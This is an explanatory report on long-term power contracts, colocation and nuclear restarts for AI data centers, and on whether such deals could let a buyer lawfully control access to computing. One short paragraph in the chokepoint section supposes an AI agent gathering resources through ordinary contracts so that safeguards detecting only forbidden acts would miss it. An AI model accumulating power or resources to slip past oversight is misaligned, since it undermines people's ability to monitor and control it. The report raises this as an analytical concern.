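# Long-term power contracts and colocation deals for data centers, and whether they can become a lawful chokepoint on computing

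## What a data center buys when it buys power

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Artificial intelligence has increased data centers' demand for electricity, and the largest now draw as much as a mid-sized city. To meet this demand, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and other operators of very large data centers, known as hyperscalers, have signed contracts of 15 to 20 years for the output of power plants. Some are paying to restart closed nuclear reactors or putting data centers next to generators. A company with enough of these deals might end up deciding who else can run computers at scale. Whether it could do so lawfully depends on what it actually gets from the deals, which is often less than the announced megawatts suggest.

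### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and chips

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast electricity flows at a given moment, while a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures an amount of electricity. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*, from the US government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 1 MW generator, which produces 1 MWh in an hour at full output and 0.5 MWh at half output.

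A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that drew 1,000 MW continuously would use 8.76 million MWh. That is about 0.2% of what U.S. utility-scale plants generated in 2025, based on the national totals in EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, estimates that real sites use only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance. At that rate, a 1,000 MW site would use between 5.3 and 7 million MWh a year.

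Power plants have the same gap between rating and output, and it varies widely by type. Nuclear plants made up 7.7% of US generating capacity in 2025 and produced about 18% of the electricity, while solar farms made up nearly 12% of capacity and produced under 7%. An announced deal for 1,000 MW of solar therefore provides much less energy than one for 1,000 MW of nuclear.

A 1,000 MW connection supports roughly 340,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Dividing 1,000 MW by the chip's own rating would give far too high a number, because each chip needs other equipment that also draws power. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for network switches and similar equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which gives a total factor of 2.44. A chart in *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), from the banking group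 MUFG, lists the B200 at 1,200 watts, so each chip needs about 2.9 kilowatts at the site's connection.

The number of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips that 1 GW can power is less certain. MUFG lists the chip at 2,300 watts, and the same multiplier gives about 178,000 chips. But Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, reported that Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, put a 1 GW site at up to 3,557 racks. Nvidia puts 72 Rubin chips in each rack, so the site would hold up to about 256,000 chips, at 3.9 kilowatts each. The lower figure applies an overhead estimated for older hardware and assumes a fairly inefficient building. For hyperscalers, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 instead of 1.4 for cooling and losses, which alone raises the count to about 208,000. A reasonable but imprecise working estimate is 250,000 current chips per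 GW.

The amount of computing a data center gets from each megawatt also varies. Epoch AI compares sites by how many of Nvidia's older H100 chips would match their performance. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of power for computing equipment and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, has less power, 946 MW, but the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, or about 50% more computing per megawatt.

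These buyers are in a hurry because their hardware loses value quickly. By Liu's other figures, a 1 GW Rubin site costs about $47 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power, while its hardware depreciates by nearly $8 billion a year, six times the electricity bill. Its owner can afford to pay well above the usual price for electricity but can't easily afford a delay.

### Energy, capacity, transmission and connection

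A data center that runs on the grid needs four things, and an announcement that a company has "secured" some number of megawatts may refer to only one of them. The details differ by region, and the examples here come from PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. Its area has more than 67 million people, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. PJM runs the wholesale markets, directs the flow of power and plans the regional network, but it doesn't own the plants or the lines. In 2025 it forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that. In January 2026 it lowered its forecast for 2030 by less than 1 GW.

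Energy is the electricity itself, measured in megawatt-hours. Once power enters the grid, nobody can trace it from a particular plant to a particular customer, so an energy contract sets who pays whom and at what price. Some contracts involve no delivery to the buyer.

Capacity has two meanings. To an engineer, it is the most a plant can produce. In a market such as PJM's, it is also a promise to be able to deliver power when the grid needs it, which generators sell separately from energy. Buyers pay for both to keep the grid reliable. *Capacity vs. Energy*, from ISO New England, another grid operator, explains that federal standards require a region to have enough resources to meet a minimum level of reliability. PJM buys capacity through auctions and charges it to the companies that supply customers, which pass the cost on. A data center may therefore have a fixed price for every megawatt-hour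 it uses and still face a capacity bill it did not foresee. Each generator can sell as capacity only as many megawatts as it has the right to deliver to the grid, under what PJM calls capacity interconnection rights.

A data center also needs transmission service to deliver its power. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) describes the two kinds that PJM has traditionally offered. Point-to-point service reserves room on the grid between a named place where power enters and a named place where it leaves. With network service, the customer lists its generators and its loads (the places where it uses power), PJM includes those loads in its planning, and the transmission owners must try to build enough lines to serve them. The charge for network service is the local transmission rate multiplied by the customer's demand when its zone peaks. If two data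 centers each normally draw 1,000 MW and only one cuts back to 200 MW at the peak, that one pays a fifth of what the other pays. The lines cost the same either way, so other customers make up the difference, which is one reason regulators now watch closely how data centers take service.

The transmission customer is usually the data center's supplier, which holds the right to move power to the data center. Under the definition quoted in FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding* (2025), electric utilities and companies that generate power for resale can take transmission service. A retail customer such as a data center can take it directly only where the state requires the owner of the lines to offer it, or where the owner volunteers.

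The last item is the physical connection, meaning the substation, transformers and lines that join the site to the grid. Requests for these go to the local transmission owner, often a utility, not to PJM. Each owner runs its own studies, sets its own requirements and plans the local upgrades, which PJM checks mainly to make sure they don't harm the wider network. The costs can be very large. Buckeye Power, an electric cooperative in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's zone, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. FERC has proposed to treat a new commercial or industrial site as a "large load", with its own studies and terms, if its peak demand is 50 MW or more and it connects at more than 69 kilovolts.

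Buying one of the four does not secure the others. A company could buy the whole output of a reactor and still have no substation to receive it. A rival with a finished connection but no long-term contract could run its machines on power bought on the ordinary market at the going price.

### Who sells it

Three kinds of seller matter to a data center. A merchant generator owns power plants and sells their output at market prices, with no captive customers to cover its costs if prices fall. A regulated utility delivers power within a territory at rates that public authorities approve, and in much of the country it also owns power plants. A retail supplier, which EIA calls a marketer, typically buys power wholesale and resells it to final customers, while the local utility delivers it.

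Utilities make most electricity sales to consumers. In 2024, according to the EIA, investor-owned utilities accounted for 56% of these sales, public and federal bodies for 15% and cooperatives for 13%. The remaining 16% came from other providers, mostly marketers, which operate in states that let customers choose their supplier. In a state without that choice, a hyperscaler that wants the output of a particular plant generally has to work through the local utility or settle for a purely financial contract. Where the law allows it, large customers also deal directly with independent generators.

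### Who regulates it

The Federal Power Act divides authority between FERC and the states by type of transaction. FERC regulates wholesale sales (sales to a buyer that will resell the power) and transmission across state lines, and it must keep the rates and terms for both "just and reasonable" and free of undue discrimination. States regulate retail sales (sales to the customer that will use the power). They also control where power plants are built and, with local governments, where data centers are built.

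Texas is a large exception. FERC has no authority over wholesale sales within the grid that covers most of the state, because those sales don't count as interstate commerce. Epoch AI has found 14 large AI data centers in Texas, more than in any other state.

Connecting a data center involves both state and federal authority, because a retail customer is attaching to interstate wires. In June 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their rules for large loads. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the order to PJM, gives the reasoning. Before a supplier can get transmission service for a data center, someone has to study whether the grid can carry the extra power. That study determines which upgrades are needed, and their cost goes into transmission rates. FERC has exclusive authority over those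 rates, so it concluded that it also has exclusive authority over the study.

In its orders, FERC claimed authority over the study and terms of transmission service, and said it did not need to decide whether it had authority over other aspects of adding large loads. It expressly left to the states the terms of retail sales to a large load, who may make those sales, and decisions on siting and construction. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the same division and calls the orders among FERC's most explicit statements on it. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* put FERC's claim a little more strongly than FERC did, observing that the agency had never before asserted jurisdiction over the connection of retail customers.

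Splitting approvals among agencies makes it harder for one buyer to gain control of computing, because no single official can grant everything the buyer needs. A state may approve a supplier while the grid study is delayed, or a county may refuse the building after everything else is in place. But the split also helps the buyer, because no regulator is responsible for reviewing everything it has acquired across plants, grids and states.

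### When an input becomes a chokepoint

An input is a chokepoint when someone controls it, rivals cannot get a substitute in time, and the holder can refuse to supply it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Control is the part of a power purchase that is easiest to overstate. The buyer of a plant's output has a claim on its energy, and perhaps its capacity, under the contract's terms and only while the contract lasts. The grid operator still decides how power flows, and the transmission owner still holds the connection.

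The argument over substitutes is mostly about time. Given ten years, a rival shut out of one power plant could probably contract with another, build gas turbines on its own land or move to a different region. But a substitute that arrives four years late may be useless to a company with $47 billion of depreciating equipment. The argument also assumes that electricity is the rival's main shortage, but the rival may be shorter of chips.

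Unlike a utility, a private contract holder can generally refuse to supply others. A local utility controls the wires, and its customers often have nowhere else to go, so it meets the first two conditions more fully than any hyperscaler does. Yet it must generally serve customers in its territory on terms that regulators approve, and FERC forbids undue discrimination in transmission. A company that has bought a plant's output for its own computers ordinarily has no such duty to its competitors and can use all the electricity itself. But it is weaker on the first two conditions, because it has a claim only on particular plants, and the grid has many others.

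The same test applies if the holder is an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) or a company acting on an agent's advice. A safeguard that detects only forbidden acts, such as theft or breaking into computers, would miss an agent that broke no rule and gathered its resources by contract, as ordinary companies do.

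## Kinds of power contract and what each gives the buyer

A hyperscaler that wants electricity for the next 15 or 20 years can take delivery from a particular plant, sign a contract that only fixes the price, buy from a licensed retail supplier, take service from the local utility on special terms, or own a plant itself. Companies announce all of these in megawatts and call many of them power purchase agreements (PPAs), but the arrangements give the buyer very different amounts of control. Some let the buyer claim everything a plant produces, while others leave the electricity in the market, where a rival can buy it.

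### Physical contracts

In a physical PPA, the buyer takes delivery of the electricity from a named plant, or at least gets title to it. According to *Physical PPA*, a guide to renewable power from the US Environmental Protection Agency, these contracts usually last 10 to 20 years. They set the price, the date the plant must start, the delivery schedule and the penalties for delivering too little. The seller builds and runs the plant and takes the risks of owning it, while the buyer gets a predictable price without paying for construction. The plant and the buyer must be in the same power market.

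A buyer has limited control over a plant that delivers through the grid. If the buyer switches off its computers for a day, the plant keeps running and someone else uses the electricity. A rival loses only the chance to contract with the same plant for the same years at a fixed price.

A plant wired only to the buyer's data center gives the buyer much more control. Companies seldom publish these contracts, but Utah's utility regulator has posted a redacted one, Williams Field Services Group's *Amended and Restated Power Purchase Agreement* (2026). Williams, a gas pipeline company, agreed to build, own and run a gas-fired plant beside a data center at Eagle Mountain, Utah. The copy omits the buyer's name, but it lists Meta as the buyer's guarantor under the original 2025 contract. Will-Power (2026), the Williams subsidiary that applied for state approval, described a system completely separate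 from that of the local utility, Rocky Mountain Power. The Public Service Commission of Utah's *Docket No. 26-2660-01* (2026) showed no decision as of early June.

Williams promised to keep the plant's committed output "exclusively available to Buyer at all times during the Term". A higher offer from someone else doesn't release it from that promise, and it agreed in advance that a court may order it to deliver rather than just pay damages. It would be hard to write a contract that gave a buyer much more control over a plant it doesn't own. But the plant did not exist before the deal, so the exclusivity took no electricity away from rivals. It would affect them only indirectly, by leaving them less gas and fewer turbines and construction crews. An exclusive contract that took an existing plant off the grid would affect them more directly.

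### Virtual contracts

A virtual PPA settles in money, with no delivery of power to the buyer. EPA's *Financial PPA* describes the usual arrangement. The buyer and the owner of a renewable plant agree on a "strike price" for each unit of electricity. The plant sells its output into the wholesale market, and the data center buys its own electricity separately. At the end of each period, typically a month, the two companies settle the difference:

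payment to buyer = (market price − strike price) × volume

When the result is negative, the buyer pays the plant's owner. Suppose the plant has an output of 500 MW and the strike price is $80 per MWh. In one hour at full output, the plant produces 500 MWh. At a market price of $50, the payment is ($50 − $80) × 500, or −$15,000, so the buyer pays the owner $15,000. At $120, it is ($120 − $80) × 500, and the owner pays the buyer $20,000. If the data center also uses 500 MWh in that hour and pays the same market price, the contract holds both sides to $80 per MWh:

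| | Market price $50 | Market price $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's market revenue | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| Settlement payment to buyer | −$15,000 | +$20,000 |
| Plant's revenue after settlement | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Data center's market bill | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| Data center's cost after settlement | $40,000 | $40,000 |

This protection works only if the price at the plant moves with the price the data center pays. If the price is $50 per MWh in the plant's region and $120 where the data center buys, the data center spends $60,000 on electricity and $15,000 on the settlement. That comes to $150 per MWh, $30 more than it would have paid without the contract. The protection also depends on the plant's output. At night a solar plant produces nothing, so the volume in the formula is zero and the data center pays the full market price.

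Companies accept these risks because a virtual PPA works almost anywhere. EPA notes that the buyer can be anywhere in the country, including states that don't allow it to buy directly from a plant, and that one contract can cover many scattered sites.

A virtual PPA is almost useless for shutting out rivals. In the hour when the price is $120 per MWh, a rival can buy those 500 MWh at that price, and the contract holder has no right to stop it. The holder does have $20,000 that the rival lacks, which could help it outlast a competitor through a long period of high prices. But the steady income from virtual PPAs also helps developers finance new plants, so these contracts may leave more electricity for everyone else.

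### Retail suppliers and utilities

A licensed retail supplier supplies a data center with energy and capacity from its own plants or from the market. In Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*, executives of the merchant generator Talen described a contract of this kind, which lets Amazon use the power at any of its sites in Pennsylvania. That flexibility helps a company that doesn't know which of its buildings will be ready first. The supplier still controls the plant, and its output goes into the grid.

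Where customers can't choose a supplier, a hyperscaler has to buy power from the utility. One option is a green tariff, a special rate under which the utility passes on the output of a particular clean plant. EnergyTech's *Utah's Landmark 525-MW Faraday Solar Project Boosts Renewable Capacity* describes one that Rocky Mountain Power offers in Utah. Meta uses it to buy the Faraday plant's energy and the right to claim that energy as clean.

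Another option is a special contract, which may give the customer no claim on any plant. In its *Agreement for Electric Service* (2026), Kenergy, a Kentucky electric cooperative, agreed to supply up to 482 MW to a new data center on land formerly owned by Century Aluminum. Kenergy's wholesale supplier, Big Rivers, will buy the electricity and capacity in the markets run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, unless the customer asks for another arrangement. The customer accepts that it has no right to the output of Big Rivers' own plants or to power from its other contracts, so the agreement does not take any generator away from other buyers. In the most severe grid emergencies, Big Rivers may cut off the data center before any other customer except those on interruptible rates.

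A utility can also build a plant for a single customer. Walton (2026), in *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant to serve Meta*, reported that state regulators had approved a gas plant for a Meta data center on condition that Meta pay all the plant's costs. The plant should start running in 2027 without a grid connection, but could connect later. Until it connects, Meta would have nearly as much practical control as the Utah buyer. Once it connects, the regulated utility that owns it could also use it to supply other customers.

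### Owning the plant

A company that owns its power plant doesn't have to negotiate for exclusive use, because it decides who may buy the output. It also doesn't lose the plant when a 15-year contract ends, and it doesn't depend on a seller that could go bankrupt. But it has to finance the plant and bear the risks of construction, breakdowns and fuel prices. The American Public Power Association reported in 2025 that Williams would invest about $1.6 billion in onsite gas generation and pipelines for an unnamed large company, backed by a 10-year contract at a mostly fixed price. A customer that built the plant itself would have $1.6 billion less to spend on chips.

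The Utah buyer may have to buy the plant even if it doesn't want to. If the Williams contract ends early, the buyout clauses generally apply, and the buyer pays a price based on a formula in the contract. The posted copy omits most of the terms, but one clause lists special cases in which the buyer need not complete the purchase, which suggests that it normally must. Until the sale closes, the buyer has "step-in rights" to enter the site and run the plant as Williams's agent. The sale would not include the gas pipeline, so the buyer might still depend on Williams for fuel.

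### Who covers an outage

A seller may owe the buyer only what one generating unit produces, or it may guarantee the supply and replace the power when the unit fails. Power Magazine reported that Talen's chief executive told investors the company's other plants could supply power during an outage at its nuclear units, although that power wouldn't count toward the carbon-free part of the deal. With a virtual PPA, the buyer loses its price protection during an outage but still gets its electricity from the grid.

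The Utah buyer has less backup if its supply fails. It has sole use of its plant, but because it stays off the grid, it can't rely on the grid's other plants. Williams designed the plant to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows for just under nine hours of lost supply a year. If the plant does worse than the contract guarantees, Williams owes damages up to a yearly cap, and after serious failures the buyer may terminate the contract, but neither remedy keeps the computers running. The plant includes batteries, but under the Utah Code (2025) a utility doesn't have to supply backup power to such a customer unless a contract explicitly provides for it.

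### Capacity and clean-energy certificates

If a buyer takes only a plant's energy, the owner can sell the capacity separately, and the grid operator can then count on the plant in a shortage. A buyer that wants to keep a plant for itself needs both the energy and the capacity, as the Utah buyer has. The Kentucky customer gets its capacity through Big Rivers one year at a time and pays the MISO auction price.

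Renewable plants also earn certificates for the electricity they generate. Only the holder of a certificate can claim to have used that clean power, and owners can sell certificates separately from the electricity. EPA warns buyers to check who gets the certificates, because in many physical PPAs the plant's owner sells them to someone else.

Announcements about certificates can make a buyer seem to have more control than it does. In *Meta, Apex Clean Energy agree to 144-MW Texas solar PPA*, DiGangi (2026) quoted the developer as saying that Meta would receive "exclusive rights to all environmental attributes associated with energy" from the project. That clause prevents another company from claiming the same clean energy, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using the electricity. In Utah, by contrast, Williams keeps all the environmental attributes and the buyer has the plant's whole output.

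### Resale

The Utah buyer may use its electricity only to run the data center, and the Kentucky customer may not sell any of what it buys. So neither can sell power to a rival or recover money by selling a surplus. The Utah contract also states that its sales are "not sales for resale", which probably helps keep the contract outside FERC's authority over wholesale power.

These bans apply only to electricity. Nothing in the Kenergy contract or the published parts of the Utah contract limits who may use the computers, so the owner of either data center could rent machines to some customers and refuse others. This matters more for control of computing than any right to trade electricity. If a contract allows resale, the buyer can also sell electricity to a partner and refuse a competitor, but its wholesale sales would then come under FERC's rules on rates and discrimination.

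### Assignment and change of control

Assignment means transferring a contract to another company. Lawyers treat it separately from a change of control, in which the same company keeps the contract but gets a new owner. Clauses on both determine whether a rival could take over a contract, and whether a buyer could gain more contracts by acquiring the companies that hold them.

Once the Utah plant is fully running, Williams can transfer the contract outside its own group without the buyer's consent only to a company with at least three years' experience with gas plants totaling 1,000 MW or more. Neither that company nor its parent can earn more than a certain share of its revenue from social media or information technology (the posted copy omits the percentage). This limit protects the buyer from having a competitor become its electricity supplier. Any other transfer requires the buyer's consent,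 which the buyer can't withhold unreasonably.

The change-of-control clause doesn't apply to a takeover of either side's ultimate parent company. A rival that bought the whole Williams group wouldn't need the buyer's consent, although it would still have to honor the exclusive supply. Whoever took over the buyer's parent would get the use of the plant without needing Williams's consent. After the plant is fully running, an acquirer could even buy just the subsidiary that holds the contract, as long as it met the credit requirements.

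The Kenergy contract lets the customer transfer its rights to an affiliate or pledge them to lenders. Any other transfer needs the consent of Kenergy and Big Rivers, which they can't unreasonably withhold. The article on assignment doesn't mention a change in the customer's ownership, so a company with enough money could acquire rights to a large amount of power by buying firms that hold such contracts, without negotiating with any generator.

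### Collateral, default and termination

Sellers want security in case the buyer can't pay, such as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee. EPA lists an investment-grade credit rating among the conditions for getting a virtual PPA. The Kentucky customer must prepay or secure a full year of capacity costs. It must also post collateral worth twice its highest expected monthly bill for everything else. If it used all 482 MW for a 30-day month at $50 per MWh, the energy alone would cost about $17 million, so the collateral would be about $35 million. Big Rivers can recalculate the amount every quarter, so the customer may have to post more just as prices rise.

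These amounts are small for a hyperscaler, but they could determine whether a start-up gets power at all. Collateral rules can therefore favor the largest buyers even when no one intends to exclude anyone.

A long contract can also end abruptly. If the Kentucky customer misses a payment, Kenergy or Big Rivers may terminate the 15-year agreement on ten days' notice. Any party may also terminate if, within three years of the agreement taking effect, the customer has neither finished the data center nor begun to draw more than 50 MW. This deadline makes it risky to sign for power merely to keep it from others.

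Sellers default too, and then even exclusive rights may not hold. US bankruptcy law allows a bankrupt company to reject some of its contracts. Under the Williams contract, the buyer could then claim its direct damages, but it might have to pursue them alongside other creditors while its data center had no power. In a virtual PPA, the buyer loses most from a default when market prices are high, because the owner then owes it money. The buyer can still get electricity, but at the full market price.

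### When prices or demand for computing fall

Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $80 per MWh for 500 MW around the clock, and the market price falls to $50 for a year. The buyer pays about $131 million more than a rival that waited. The Utah buyer couldn't use cheaper power elsewhere as an excuse to stop paying, and a virtual PPA would cost its holder the same amount through the settlement formula. But by the Foxconn chairman's figures for a 1 GW site, the hardware in a 500 MW data center would lose nearly $4 billion of value in that year. The extra $131 million is about 3% of that loss, and a company can bear it as long as its computers are earning money.

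A fall in demand for computing is more dangerous, because the buyer then loses the income it was counting on to pay for the power. Under the Williams contract, the buyer's obligations remain even if it uses less electricity, and the monthly charges cover capacity, fixed operating costs and reserved gas as well as fuel. The buyer can't sell the surplus, and Williams can't offer the committed output to anyone else unless the two companies change the contract, so the plant could stand idle while the buyer kept paying for it.

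Talen's arrangement with Amazon is easier on the buyer. Amazon must take minimum amounts of power that rise over time. A Talen executive told investors that if Amazon falls short, it makes a payment based on the gap between the contract price and the market price, up to a cap. At the prices in the earlier example, a buyer that took 100 MWh too little would owe $3,000 when the market price was $50. At $120 it should owe nothing, because the supplier could resell the power for more than the contract price. Either way, the power goes to another customer, so a buyer couldn't use such a contract to keep unused power off the market.

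Utilities worry about who pays for a plant or line if the data center it was meant for shrinks or closes. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) treats special tariffs for large customers as one of the main protections against these stranded costs. The Kentucky cooperatives avoid much of the problem by buying power from the market, while in Texas Meta has to cover the whole cost of its plant. A company that owned its plant would have no one to share the loss with. It could sell the output if the plant had a grid connection, but a plant without one might have no other customer.

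Data centers account for most of the growth in demand that PJM forecasts, so a slump in computing would probably lower electricity prices. Buyers would then owe their largest payments just as their own revenue fell. A company that had signed for much more power than it needed, to block competitors, would face the greatest risk.

A buyer can face the same bills if its data center is late. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled labor and equipment, along with local opposition, were threatening even prominent projects backed by large technology companies. Under the Utah contract, if the plant is ready and the buyer isn't, the plant counts as having started commercial operation, and monthly charges can begin before the buyer has any computers to run.

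## Buying from existing, upgraded and restarted nuclear plants

The United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors, according to *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026), a post by Google's head of energy. They run around the clock and already have grid connections, so their owners can offer large amounts of steady power without building anything. Some technology companies buy output that a plant already produces. Others pay for an uprate, an upgrade that raises a reactor's output, or agree to buy power from a closed reactor so that its owner can afford to restart it. Uprates and restarts add electricity to the grid, while buying existing output does so only if the plant would otherwise have closed.

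Microsoft's contract for power from a reactor at Three Mile Island is the easiest to follow from start to finish because the seller had to explain the project's difficulties to federal regulators.

### Microsoft's contract for Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, had two reactors. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979, but Unit 1 kept running until 2019 (Acharya, 2026, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*). It shut down with 15 years left on its license, largely because its electricity cost too much to compete.

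In September 2024 its owner, the merchant generator Constellation, announced that it would restart the 835 MW unit as the Crane Clean Energy Center and sell the output to Microsoft for 20 years. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, Microsoft is buying all the energy, capacity and clean-energy attributes for data centers across PJM's region. Pillsbury's *Nuclear-Powered Data Center Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of deals, lists a price of about $100 per MWh. If Crane produces 93% of its maximum output, as Constellation's fleet did in the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft will pay about $680 million a year, or $13.6 billion over 20 years. The restart costs $1.6 billion.

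For that money Microsoft gets a claim on everything the plant sells but no direct power line from it. Constellation's *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver* (2026), a filing with FERC, describes a front-of-the-meter contract under which Crane delivers its full output to the grid. Microsoft therefore has far less physical control than the buyer of the Utah gas plant.

In 2025 the Department of Energy also closed a $1 billion loan to Constellation for the restart. The loan could cover more than 60% of the project's cost. Constellation has to repay it, but taxpayers bear part of the risk if the project fails.

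The next approval must come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Constellation has asked it for an exemption and three license amendments, which would let Crane produce power until April 19, 2034, when the old license was due to expire. The NRC approved an amendment on fuel in the second quarter of 2026, and in June it published a draft finding that the restart would have no significant environmental effect. It had finalized that finding by September 28, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), but had not yet authorized the reactor to operate.

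Even that authorization would cover only part of Microsoft's contract. Twenty years of deliveries starting in 2027 would end in 2047, 13 years after the license expires. Constellation plans to seek an extension to 2054, and most of the power Microsoft has agreed to buy depends on the NRC approving it.

### The connection problem

Constellation could restart the reactor and still be unable to deliver all its power. Under PJM's rules, the owner of a closed plant loses its capacity interconnection rights after a year unless it files a request for a new project. Unit 1 had been shut for five years when Constellation announced the restart, so the company had to reapply for a connection. In May 2025 PJM put Crane on a faster track, along with 50 other projects that it considered close to ready.

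PJM then studied how Crane would affect the grid. PJM's *Motion to Intervene and Comments* (2026) summarizes the results, which came out in October 2025 and listed 70 reinforcements that had to be in place before Crane could deliver its full output. They included hundreds of miles of new high-voltage lines, some as far away as West Virginia, with completion dates as late as December 2030. Constellation couldn't speed them up by offering to pay, because PJM had planned the lines before Crane applied and had already assigned their whole cost to electricity customers.

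Until the last line was ready, PJM would decide each year how much of Crane's output the grid could take. PJM was prepared to recognize up to 803 MW of capacity, but these yearly decisions would have made it uncertain how much Constellation could deliver. Limits on output could also have damaged the plant. Constellation told FERC that long periods below full power can cause vibration and wear in a nuclear unit's equipment.

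Constellation found a way to avoid much of the delay at Crane by transferring capacity interconnection rights from Eddystone, another of its plants, near Philadelphia. The two plants are about 100 miles apart but send power over some of the same lines. When PJM studies a new plant, it models the grid with that plant running and looks for lines that would overload. It also has to leave room for existing plants that hold these rights. If Crane takes over Eddystone's rights, its power replaces Eddystone's on the shared lines instead of adding to it. Some of the overloads then disappear from Crane's study, and Crane no longer has to wait for the new lines meant to prevent them. The exchange isn't necessarily one for one, because the two plants don't affect every line equally.

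Eddystone had spare rights because of an unusual federal order. Constellation had planned to close Units 3 and 4, two 380 MW oil and gas units about 50 years old, on May 31, 2025. The day before, the Department of Energy ordered that they stay available because of an emergency shortage of power. Its later orders kept them running but barred them from counting as capacity, which left 760 MW of rights unused.

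PJM's rules made it hard to transfer Eddystone's rights to Crane. Before a unit gives up its status as a capacity resource, PJM's independent market monitor normally checks whether the change would give anyone market power. The rules also barred Constellation from changing Crane's application at that stage. If Constellation had withdrawn the application and applied again, it probably couldn't have gotten a connection agreement before 2028. If it had given up Eddystone's status first, it would have had a year to use the rights or lose them, and PJM might not have let Crane have them. So in March 2026 Constellation asked FERC to waive all these rules.

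The market monitor objected that the request did not meet FERC's criteria for a waiver. PJM did not oppose it, but asked FERC to limit any ruling to the facts of this case and noted that it had not reviewed Constellation's analysis. FERC granted the waiver on June 1. Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026) lists FERC's four tests: Constellation had to be acting in good faith, and the waiver had to be limited, solve a concrete problem and harm no third parties. FERC reasoned that the rights would otherwise sit idle while Eddystone ran under the emergency orders.

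The waiver allows the transfer but doesn't guarantee full delivery. FERC found only that it "may reduce or eliminate" the reinforcements Crane has to wait for. PJM will determine through its studies how many of the 760 MW Crane can use and which lines it still needs. Constellation calculated that the transfer could allow full delivery as early as 2027. But PJM built its study around conditions in 2028, so a plant that starts before June 2028 still needs an interim study. Constellation's executives had said they could restart the reactor even if FERC refused the waiver.

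In September 2026 Constellation said the restart was ahead of schedule, and its chief executive, Joe Dominguez, expects it in the second half of 2027. As of October, no commercial reactor was known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026).

Constellation held the scarce grid rights, which is the important point for control of computing. Microsoft had bought the reactor's whole output, but only Constellation could offer Eddystone's place on the grid. A newcomer with no old plant in the right area would have had to wait for the transmission lines. If Eddystone had closed on schedule, its rights would have lapsed at the end of May 2026 unless Constellation had claimed them for another project, and other developers could have benefited from the freed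 grid capacity. A hyperscaler in a hurry therefore has a reason to sign with a company that owns many plants, because that company has more ways to solve a connection problem.

### Two other restarts

Google's contract for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa resembles Microsoft's. Pillsbury lists it as a 25-year purchase of 615 MW from the plant's owner, NextEra Energy, with deliveries to the grid by the first quarter of 2029 if regulators approve. A storm damaged the plant in August 2020, two months before it was due to close. At the time, the closure was expected to save Iowa customers $300 million because wind and other sources were cheaper. NextEra, too, obtained waivers from FERC to help restart its plant.

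Palisades, in Michigan, is also being restarted, but without a technology company as its customer. Entergy closed the plant in 2022 when it left the nuclear business. Holtec bought the plant and began to dismantle it, but state officials who wanted to keep the jobs and the power persuaded the company to restart it instead. Its contracted buyers are rural electric cooperatives, which supply their own members.

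Restarting Palisades, Crane and Duane Arnold would return 2.25 GW, and subtracting the other two leaves about 800 MW for Palisades. The Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for all three. Palisades received a $1.5 billion loan, 50% more than Crane's, although its reactor is slightly smaller. It also received money from the state. So a closed reactor can attract enough support to restart without a hyperscaler, though in this case the public lent more.

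Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that the owners could make these old plants safe to operate but weren't spending enough to do it. He said part of the problem is that the plants were designed for the weather of an earlier era. If the NRC agrees, the repairs could delay the power Google and Microsoft are counting on.

### Uprates and existing output

An uprate adds power at a plant that already has a site, staff and grid connection. The owner typically installs better turbines, steam generators and digital controls. In October 2026 Google agreed to support uprates at 11 Constellation reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and to buy the additional 890 MW for 20 years. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) reported that Constellation expects to finish the first uprate by 2028 and to invest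 more than $4.3 billion, and that Google expects all the uprates to be complete before the end of 2032.

That is about $4.8 million per megawatt, two and a half times the figure for restarting Crane. A buyer willing to pay that much must value steady power highly or have few cheaper ways to get it soon.

Google will also buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants in PJM for 15 years under a separate agreement, so three-quarters of the 3,590 MW total isn't new power. Constellation will use Google's Gemini AI software to plan the uprates and improve the output of its plants.

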